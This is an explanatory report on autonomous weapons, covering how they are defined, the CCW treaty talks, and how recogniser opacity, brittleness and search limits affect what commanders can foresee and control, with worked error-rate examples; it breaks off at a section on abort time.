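# Autonomous Weapons: How Their Design Affects Command, Accountability and Officer Training

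## What an autonomous weapon is and who takes part in its use

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human decisions once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). For decades, navies have used automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and air forces have used missiles that home in on enemy radars. Newer designs use cameras and machine learning to recognise vehicles or people. Because the weapon selects the targets, the people who answer for the attack must make their judgements either before release, without knowing exactly what the weapon will meet, or in the seconds when somebody can still stop it. How well they can do this depends on how engineers built the weapon and what its users have learned about it.

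### The American test and three weapons that meet it

The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override while they run but which do not wait for the operator before firing. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as "a person", so the meaning has hardly changed.

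Nearly everything turns on the word "select". Did a person pick out the particular thing that the weapon hits, or did the weapon?

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has had at sea since 1980, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. Its radar searches for fast objects approaching the ship. A computer uses an object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, opens fire, tracks both the target and the gun's shells, and corrects the aim. In automatic mode, the crew doesn't approve any of these steps but can stop the gun. The Phalanx's target profile, the set of sensed features that causes a weapon to treat something as a target, consists of a few measurements of motion.

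A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. Only some are autonomous. The Israeli Harpy carries a receiver tuned to radar signals. It is autonomous because its crew chooses the area and the types of radar but not the individual radar, and cannot recall the original model after launch. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so they are not autonomous.

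The hardest case is a drone that recognises vehicles with a trained neural network. To train this kind of software, developers give it many thousands of labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In flight, it might label a camera frame "armoured vehicle, 0.87", where the number is a score for how well the image fits the label. Suppose an operator marks a truck on the screen, and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the radio link. A person selected the truck, so the American term for the drone is "semi-autonomous". If the drone instead flies to a square on the map and attacks the first object that scores above 0.8, it is autonomous. The two drones could have the same camera, network and explosive charge, and differ only in a software setting.

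People have criticised the test for its breadth. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many scholars share. They point out that it covers landmines and purely mechanical devices as well as sophisticated AI and, read literally, combat dogs and even human soldiers. The directive deals with some of these cases by limiting its scope rather than narrowing its definition. According to the summary in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the policy excludes mines, cyber operations, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

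Narrower definitions have a worse fault, because they can exclude every weapon that armed forces have or are likely to want. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. It softened the wording in 2022. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the weapons at issue were ones that nobody could switch off once started and that learned beyond human expectations while operating. Few armed forces would want to buy such a weapon. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that guarantee in advance that the weapon does not exist. They also object to those that require learning in the field, since nobody could properly test a weapon that may alter its own program. The American test puts a forty-year-old gun and a machine-learning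 drone under one label, although they pose very different problems, but it identifies the moment when humans stop making decisions about the target, which is what matters to anyone who has to command the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers often sort weapons by where a person stands in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon senses, chooses a target and fires. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires on each target only after someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, it fires unless someone stops it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. Under the American test, only the last two arrangements make a weapon autonomous. A Phalanx in automatic mode has its crew on the loop, but the crew can also set the gun to require approval before it fires. The original Harpy leaves its crew out of the loop.

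Classifying operators as in, on or out of the loop is useful but coarse. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar six kilometres from a ship arrives in 20 seconds. The ship's gun has to open fire well before that, so the sailor supervising it has perhaps ten seconds to notice a mistake, be sure of it and press a button. That sailor is on the loop by design but nearly out of it in practice. Being in the loop does not guarantee much control either. An operator who approves sixty targets an hour has a minute for each, and the label does not show what the operator knew about any of them. An operator's position can also change during a flight. If a drone sets off under supervision and jamming breaks the link, its operator is out of the loop from then on, regardless of what the commander thought they were authorising.

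It is uncertain how much such weapons are already used in combat. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but not on a wide scale. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes most of the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them from far away.

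A decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who then decides, falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. For example, one might search drone footage and intercepted signals and produce a ranked list of buildings, after which a pilot drops an ordinary bomb on one of them. Decision-support systems share some problems with autonomous weapons, and campaigners often discuss the two together. People may be unable to see how the software produced its list (opacity), it may perform badly in conditions unlike those it learned from (brittleness), and a tired analyst may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). The remedies differ, however. If a person has to approve every target, a weapon is no longer autonomous. With decision support a person already approves every target, so any remedy has to give that person better information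 and more time to think. Investigators can also ask that person after a bad strike why they chose the building, which they cannot do after an autonomous attack because nobody chose it.

### The people behind one attack

Suppose a brigade sends a vehicle-recognising drone to attack armoured vehicles on a stretch of road at night. Years earlier, its designers chose the training pictures, set the recognition score above which the drone attacks, and decided whether to fit an abort button. If they set a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors by mistake. The commander has to work with the threshold they chose, and may not know it exists.

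Testers then measured how often the network mistook a tractor for an armoured car. Their figures apply only to the conditions they tested, so if they never tested in snow, the error rate in snow is unknown. A legal reviewer carried out the weapons review, which is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before it is used. The reviewer may have set limits, such as a ban on use in towns.

The commander, here meaning the officer who authorises this particular use, sets the area, the hours and the permitted kinds of target, relying on intelligence about who else uses the road. The operator activates the drone and, where the design allows, watches it and can stop it. Beforehand, a maintainer cleans the lens, calibrates the sensors and loads the software. If the maintainer loads an older version than the one tested, the testers' figures do not describe the drone in use.

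American policy puts duties on several of these people. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as quoted in *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from the government-technology vendor Carahsoft. Someone must first show that the weapon performs properly "under realistic conditions", according to the department's own summary. Human Rights Watch noted that the directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of failure.

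### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three rules for attacks with any weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully in writing. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or their property, and sparing fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* are checking the target as far as feasible, choosing the means and timing that endanger civilians least, warning them where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

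The protocol's wording presupposes a human decision-maker. It places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and words like "expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" refer to what a person knew and could have done at the time. A sensor can help with distinction, sometimes better than a soldier can. Only armed forces run certain air-defence radars, so a munition that homes in on their signal will seldom mistake a civilian object for a military one. Proportionality is much harder to delegate to a machine. If the radar stands beside a clinic, the lawfulness of the strike depends on how many people are inside and how much the radar matters to the operation, which the munition's receiver cannot detect. Someone must therefore make that judgement beforehand for every place the munition might strike.

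Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, told NPR that the commander "remains accountable" under the law, adding, "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Hinds also objected on moral grounds that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a line, and that better technology will not fix this. A military could accept the legal point and still field autonomous weapons, provided that its commanders understand them well enough to judge, and design, testing and training can do a great deal to help with that. They cannot resolve the moral objection, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

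### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After three rounds of informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group's most recent mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

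The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon in terms close to the American ones, as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group agreed a final report in September 2026. Its definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, adds that the weapon can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". This addition narrows the definition less than it seems to. Lundgren and Wood point out that a system built only to hit missiles can also cause deaths when the debris falls on a town.

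The CCW's Seventh Review Conference considered what to do with the draft from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

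Russia held that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed discussing non-binding guidelines for five years. Israel had also signalled beforehand that it was reluctant to accept binding rules.

The closest account of the last night is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. In his account, the text on the screen at around two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference adopted that version, under which the states will "elaborate, by consensus,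 an instrument", before dawn on Saturday 21 November.

The experts' group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the states will not decide whether it is binding until the end of the drafting. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one because it covers a whole instrument rather than "elements of an instrument", but Russia, the United States and every other state can still veto each later step. Until the end of 2028 at the earliest, officers will have to work from the existing rules on attacks and from national policies such as Directive 3000.09. The ICRC's appeal for "meaningful human control" over the use of force is not binding, and states dispute what the phrase would require.

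### A new American command

The United States is reorganising its forces around these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, and a four-star officer would lead this one.

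The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. On 30 November, officials issued a schedule for setting it up, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the headquarters working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the officials wrote that if no legislation comes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

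The mission in the memo is mostly about quantity and cost, and centres on "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" is broader than "autonomous", and many of the drones in question may have a remote pilot who picks every target. The project's leaders set 4 December 2026, early in the schedule, as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics, which will directly affect who operates and maintains the drones. Once those jobs exist, each service will have to decide what the people in them need to know.

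## Design properties that decide what a commander can foresee

A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon has to predict what it will attack without knowing exactly what it will encounter. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood discusses a United Nations report's example of a drone that maps the inside of a tunnel network. However reliable the drone is, nobody can say beforehand which way it will turn, because nobody has seen the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers on such a mission, and argues that what matters is whether people can predict how the machine will respond to a given situation. Scouts and analysts can find out more about the tunnels, but how predictably the drone responds to them depends mostly on choices engineers made years earlier.

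### Fixed rules and learned recognisers

According to Wood, the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use in 2024 followed clear targeting rules, and most used no AI. They include radar-homing missiles, guns like the Phalanx, and anti-tank munitions that detect heavy vehicles by ground vibration, sound or radar.

The Phalanx gun follows a simple rule, which is to fire at any object that approaches faster than a certain speed on a course that will bring it within a certain distance. A commander who knows this rule can foresee the gun's mistakes. A friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship meets the same conditions as a missile, so the commander keeps friendly jets off that course or sets the gun to wait for approval.

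Nobody can write such a page for a learned recogniser, because nobody states during its training what makes something an armoured vehicle. Someone has to test it to find out whether it will mistake a combine harvester with a long unloading pipe for a tank. As Wood notes, developers cannot train a system on every object from every angle in every kind of weather, so it will always be capable of surprising people.

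Armed forces accept this because it is hard to write rules that identify targets by their appearance, and because an enemy can defeat a radar-homing munition by switching off the radar. Designers can restore some foresight by using fixed rules instead of a recogniser where they work, and by using them to limit what the recogniser can select where they don't. They might let the drone attack only objects that are longer than six metres, have a hot engine and are on a particular road. A commander can reason about each of these conditions, which prevent some wrong attacks but don't correct the recogniser's choices among the objects that meet them.

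### The target profile

To predict a weapon's mistakes, a commander needs to know what else fits its target profile. Profiles of objects are generally safer than profiles of people. Lundgren and Wood observe that machines identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they assess whether a person is a combatant. Few civilian objects share a tank's shape, weight and heat, but a fighter can look just like a farmer, and a gesture may be the only sign that a soldier is trying to surrender. If a weapon targets people, its commander therefore cannot foresee whom it will treat as a fighter. Restricting the profile to military equipment removes much of that uncertainty, though attacks on vehicles will still kill their crews.

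A learned recogniser may also use a different profile from the one its designers intended. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) measured this gap in a common type of image-recognition network and found that the network relied heavily on an object's surroundings. After standard training, it labelled 95.8% of ordinary test images correctly. It still labelled 82.4% correctly when the researchers greyed out the object itself, and 79.4% when they used a grey box that also hid the object's outline.

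A network that learned from photographs of tanks on muddy tracks may be responding partly to the mud. A commander who believes the target profile is "tank" will not foresee an attack on a tractor on a muddy track. The researchers also tried a training method that discourages the use of background. It reduced correct answers with the object greyed out to 50.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 91.4%. An armed force that compared the two networks only on ordinary images would buy the one that relies more on background.

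### Opacity

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot see how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle.

A system is opaque in practice if someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but the people concerned lack one or both. The network may have too many connections for anyone to trace, or its makers may retrain it every few weeks or months, so that each version is obsolete before reviewers finish examining it. Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, complain in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that companies keep their methods closed for fear of losing their competitive edge. They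 suggest contracts that open a system to trusted government partners but no one else.

Opacity in principle means that nobody, including the designers, can say how the system reaches its answers. The layers of a network may encode patterns that no person can interpret. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) compares the problem to predicting the motion of three bodies in space that attract one another. Physicists know the equations exactly but have no general formula for where the bodies will be, so they have to compute the answer step by step. Similarly, engineers can print out every value in a network but still have to run it to find out what it does.

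An opaque recogniser may give the same answer to the same image every time, but the commander still cannot foresee which conditions will cause a mistake, and so which limits would prevent one. Wood and Rebera imagine a recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons nobody could have predicted. A guard reviewing the footage would see that the person has no weapon and dismiss the alert, but an autonomous weapon controlled by the same recogniser would attack. Wood and Rebera's remedy relies largely on the practical judgement of the people who deploy such weapons.

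Engineers can also help commanders foresee what a weapon will do by using smaller networks, releasing new versions less often, and splitting the task into stages that people can check. For example, one network might find wheels, tracks and gun barrels, and a written rule might then decide which combinations count as a tank. But William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether anyone could explain the combined output of several linked AI systems, even if each one made sense by itself.

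Opacity matters less where mistakes are unlikely. Wood's example is dogfighting software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software beat human pilots in a number of areas, and nobody can fully trace its choices, but a fighter jet in a dogfight is hard to confuse with anything civilian.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from those in training, including in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a recogniser that was trained on vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

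They also describe a less obvious case, in which developers train a weapon on pictures from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. After each trial the developers adjust it to do better there, and it gradually gets worse in the tropics, although its training included tropical scenes. A commander who asks whether the weapon was trained on jungle pictures will be told truthfully that it was, and may wrongly conclude that it works well in the jungle. It would be better to ask where the weapon was last tested.

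The recogniser's scores give little warning of errors. A score of 0.87 for "armoured vehicle" does not mean an 87% chance of being right, and scores can stay high as accuracy drops. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a common method of estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its outputs tends to overestimate it once conditions have changed. The paper proposes a correction that compares the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data, which should work best when the mix in the field is similar.

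Designers can also add a separate monitor that compares incoming images with the training data and stops the weapon from attacking when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines whether such monitors detect a change and how long they take to react, using a search-and-rescue drone as its example. The delay could be decisive for a weapon, since a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. Training can make the recogniser itself less sensitive to new conditions, but *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that stronger protection has its own drawback.

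### The same weapon in two places

Snow, dust and unfamiliar terrain change how the images look, which statisticians call covariate shift. A commander can also be surprised by label shift, in which the images look the same and only the proportion of targets among them changes.

Suppose a drone's recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles it sees and 2% of the civilian ones. These figures are invented, and testers would need many trials to establish real ones. The drone flies over two districts, each with 1,000 vehicles.

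| | District A: 20 military vehicles | District B: 200 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.6 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 92% |

In district A, about half of the flags are wrong because there are few military vehicles to find and the 980 civilian vehicles give the recogniser far more chances to make a mistake. Its error rates are no higher there. In general, if a share *p* of the vehicles is military, the share of flags that are right is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

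An officer who has spent a month in district B has good reason to trust the drone. If the unit then moves to district A, the camera, software and test report stay the same, and the officer may not realise that the next attack is as likely as not to hit a civilian. The recogniser would be right as often in A as in B only if it flagged about 0.16% of civilian vehicles, a twelfth of its actual rate.

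An adjustable threshold would let commanders reduce the number of wrong flags. If a stricter setting flagged 80% of military vehicles and 0.2% of civilian ones, it would produce 16 correct flags and about two wrong ones in district A, but it would miss four military vehicles instead of one. Adding a second sensor would help more if its mistakes were unrelated to the camera's. If it had the same error rates as the camera at the original setting, and the drone attacked only when both agreed, there would be about 18 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones. Mistakes are rarely that independent, however, because both sensors may misclassify the same object, such as a tractor towing a long pipe. With either method, somebody has to estimate how many of the vehicles in the area are military. Designers could build planning software that requires users to enter this estimate and then calculates the likely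 share of wrong attacks.

### Change after fielding

A test result applies to one version of the software in one period. Even if the software is unchanged, its performance can decline as the enemy adopts new vehicles or camouflage. If engineers retrain it to keep up, they may create new errors while fixing old ones, because retraining changes internal values that all of its answers depend on. A version that has learned to spot tanks under netting might start to flag market stalls under awnings. The commander's experience with the old version is then a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

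US Directive 3000.09 calls for another review after a substantial update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial" or specify how often to re-examine a system that its makers keep retraining.

A weapon that learns in use alters its own program during a mission, so two drones that started out identical could behave differently after a day in different valleys. Lundgren and Wood consider it illegal to deploy such a weapon. They argue that a state could not establish in advance that its use would be lawful, as the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and might be unable to direct it at a specific target or limit its effects. Wood's earlier article was more cautious, and cited legal scholars who think learning in use calls for a much stricter review but does not automatically make a weapon unlawful.

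Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, treats control as a matter of degree. How much unpredictability is acceptable depends on the size of the warhead, the weapon's range, how near civilians are and what is at stake. Miller adds that unpredictability may be low if the weapon cannot learn during a mission. Similarly, the Geneva experts' draft text (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

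The obvious design is to let the weapon record what it sees, retrain it at a base, test the new version and only then issue it, with a version number that the commander can check. This lets the commander foresee the weapon's behaviour again, but it delays updates. If the enemy changes its camouflage every month and a proper test takes three months, the force must choose between an outdated version that it understands and a current one that hasn't been properly tested.

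### Which weapons need extra oversight

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a team of Harvard researchers and a scholar at the US Army War College, turn these worries into a test. They want extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

1. It cannot function without machine learning or similar AI methods, and these bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
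2. At least one capability that needs machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force or to advice on them, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The vehicle-recognising drone meets both. The radar-homing Harpy does not, because it tracks its targets by simple means and behaves predictably.

One objection is that the criteria are too broad. Because they include the word "advice", they cover decision-support systems. The team's examples include both Project Maven, an American system that helps analysts and commanders find targets, and the Lancet, a Russian flying bomb. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, so rules should name the specific systems they cover. A regulator who put Maven and the Lancet in one category might require an abort button for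 Maven, which has nothing to abort. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include advisory systems because people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure.

The criteria can also be too narrow. They leave out the Harpy because its response to a radar signal is predictable, even though the harm it does is unpredictable if the radar stands beside a clinic. Lundgren and Wood's approach would cover the Harpy because it describes each weapon by what it does autonomously and what it attacks. The team's first criterion may also leave a loophole by requiring that machine learning be "necessary". A manufacturer could add a manual mode and argue that the drone works without its network.

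The criteria are most useful for deciding which systems need a machine-learning specialist among their reviewers, because they identify systems whose mistakes nobody can work out from a written rule. They are a poor guide to which weapons endanger civilians, so a state that adopted them would still need rules for weapons they don't cover, such as the Harpy.

### What explanation methods can show

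Researchers have developed explainable AI methods to find out why a network gave a particular answer. For image recognisers, these methods usually produce a heatmap. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works backwards from the score for a label to find the areas of the image that raised it, and colours them in. If the map for "armoured vehicle" highlights the road instead of the vehicle, the designers have found a fault that they could not have seen from the accuracy figure alone.

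A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network drew its evidence from, but not how the network interpreted that evidence. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same dog photograph looked almost the same, although one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

Some maps are wrong even about which parts of an image the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier experiments that found such failures. Some methods were insensitive to the network's internal values, so their maps cannot have reflected what it had learned. Several ranked the importance of parts of an image hardly better than chance. Imperceptible changes to an image could alter the map. The usual check is to remove the highlighted areas and see whether the network's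 score drops, but the result depends on choices such as what the researcher puts in their place.

A neater map can be a worse guide to what a network used. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a later variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 pictures of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ drew tight outlines around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's highlighting spread over the whole hand and beyond. When the researchers left visible only the area that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, so that map had left out most of what the network used. Each cell of the maps covered 16 by 16 pixels. At that resolution, a distant truck 30 pixels long would be about two cells long, too few to show whether the network had responded to a gun barrel or a ladder.

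### Whether armed forces should insist on explanations

The first argument for systems that explain their conclusions is accountability. The Forge, an Australian defence site, warns that commanders who cannot account for a system's conclusion may not meet their own doctrine's standard of justification. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a lack of transparency can make a weapon's use a breach of the law of armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. How much understanding is enough remains unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes that off-the-shelf products and unclear guidelines are already making such commitments harder to keep in Ukraine and Gaza.

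Wood accepts that explanations help designers, and engineers who investigate a failure, but doubts that they help the people who use the weapon. Nobody can read them once the weapon is beyond its operator's reach. A list of possible reasons before launch would be too long to use or incomplete. An operator who supervises the weapon has only seconds to read an explanation, so it would have to be short and omit the subtle factors. Wood also fears that explanations would make a weapon seem easy to use, and that armed forces would then cut the training operators need on that particular system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise rank performance in realistic conditions above interpretability, for which they see no good common standard.

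Boothby raises the main difficulty with relying on performance alone, which is that a system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. The network that recognised objects by their backgrounds did this. The same faulty reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer. Boothby also notes that people can usually identify and learn from a human's mistake but may never discover what went wrong inside an AI system.

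Part of the disagreement comes from treating "predictable" and "explainable" as synonyms. In a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks, Australia's delegate acknowledged that some delegations want both words in the text, and said that they have separate technical meanings. A network can be predictable in conditions where testers have tried it many times, even if nobody can explain it, and in those conditions a commander can manage without an explanation. Explanations become valuable in untested conditions, because they would indicate whether the weapon's success is likely to carry over to a new place. But Lindelauf and Meerveld report that explanations of object recognisers often get worse when the data shift, so they are least dependable where a commander would need them most. They are therefore more useful in the laboratory, where designers can use them to find a fault like the muddy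 track and testers can then check for it. A commander who has to send the weapon somewhere it hasn't been tested should not rely on a heatmap to predict how it will perform there.

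## Design properties that decide what a commander can limit or stop

A commander who cannot predict every choice an autonomous weapon will make may still be able to limit where it goes, how long it searches and what it attacks, and perhaps to call it off. Each of these depends on what the designers built in. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, propose combining three kinds of control to make up for the weapon's unpredictability:

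- *Controls on the weapon's parameters of use* restrict the type of target and the task, limit the time and area, constrain the effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safes.
- *Controls on the environment* keep the weapon away from civilians, or keep civilians away while it operates.
- *Controls through human–machine interaction* let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

On one view, the law requires enough control for the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them. A commander can sometimes clear a road of civilians whatever the weapon is, but cannot set a two-hour limit on a drone that has no timer or recall one that has no radio.

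### Area, time and target type

The US military has long restricted its autonomous weapons to targets that match an on-board library, and has limited the area and duration of their searches, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s shows how the area a weapon has to search grows with time. A crew fired it towards a ship's estimated position, and if the ship had moved, the missile searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship travelling at 55 km an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, or about 9,500 square kilometres after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, and with it the number of other ships the missile might find.

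The same concern ended the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying munition that hunted for missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for anything that matched a target in its library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

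A long search is not always dangerous. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, was tethered in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could wait far longer than LOCAAS could fly, but it did not attack surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. If it relies on satellite navigation and the enemy jams the signal, it may drift out of the permitted area while its software still places it inside. Designers can have it compare the ground with stored images, or end the mission when its position estimate becomes too uncertain. The limit should also apply to where the warhead can do harm, not just to where the weapon flies. If fragments can wound people 100 metres away, a weapon allowed to attack at the edge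 of the area can injure someone 100 metres outside it.

Time limits are harder to defeat, since a clock needs no outside signal and an empty battery ends the flight even if the software fails. Limits on target type depend on the categories the designers trained the recogniser to find. A commander can permit attacks on tanks and forbid attacks on lorries if the recogniser was trained to find each separately, but not if it was trained on a single category of "military vehicle".

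### How the risk adds up

Suppose 15 civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area, and each faces a 2% risk that the weapon will wrongly attack it. These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below. One vehicle has a 0.98 chance of avoiding a wrongful attack, so if the risks are independent, the chance that *n* vehicles all avoid one is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

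| Length of search | Civilian vehicles, on average | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 7.5 | 14% |
| Two hours | 30 | 45% |
| Six hours | 90 | 84% |

The recogniser is equally accurate in every row. A commander who hears "2%" and authorises a six-hour search has accepted that a mistake is likely. Reducing the traffic lowers the risk as much as reducing the time. If a smaller area had five civilian vehicles an hour, a six-hour search would expose 30 vehicles, and the risk would be 45%, the same as for two hours in the larger area.

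A cap on the number of attacks can prevent repeated mistakes, though the first is just as likely. Over six hours, a weapon with plenty of ammunition would make 1.8 wrongful attacks on average (90 × 0.02). If it had to stop after each attack and wait for new permission, someone could look at the result before it attacked again. However, it might destroy one tank and let the rest of the column drive past while it waited.

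A recogniser's mistakes have causes, but the calculation treats the chance of a mistake as independent for each vehicle. The 2% error rate might arise because one civilian vehicle in fifty is a tractor towing a long pipe, and the recogniser mistakes every one for a target. The weapon could then search a road far from any farm all day without a wrongful attack, but might make one within minutes near farms at harvest time.

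Using several identical weapons makes this worse. Suppose ten drones each watch a different road, each meets one civilian lorry at dawn, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly attacking it. If their errors were independent, there would be an 18% chance of at least one wrongful attack and practically no chance of ten. But the drones run the same software, and if low sun makes that software mistake lorries for armoured vehicles, it will do so on every road at once. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that no drone attacks and a 2% chance that all ten do. The average number of wrongful attacks is 0.2 either way, but with the shared flaw they happen on fewer mornings and kill far more people when they do. A long run without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the drones are safe.

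For the same reason, a second identical drone is a poor check on the first. Once one drone has attacked a lorry, the commander should suspect all of them, so a single command that stops the whole fleet may be more useful than ten separate abort buttons.

### Seconds left for a veto

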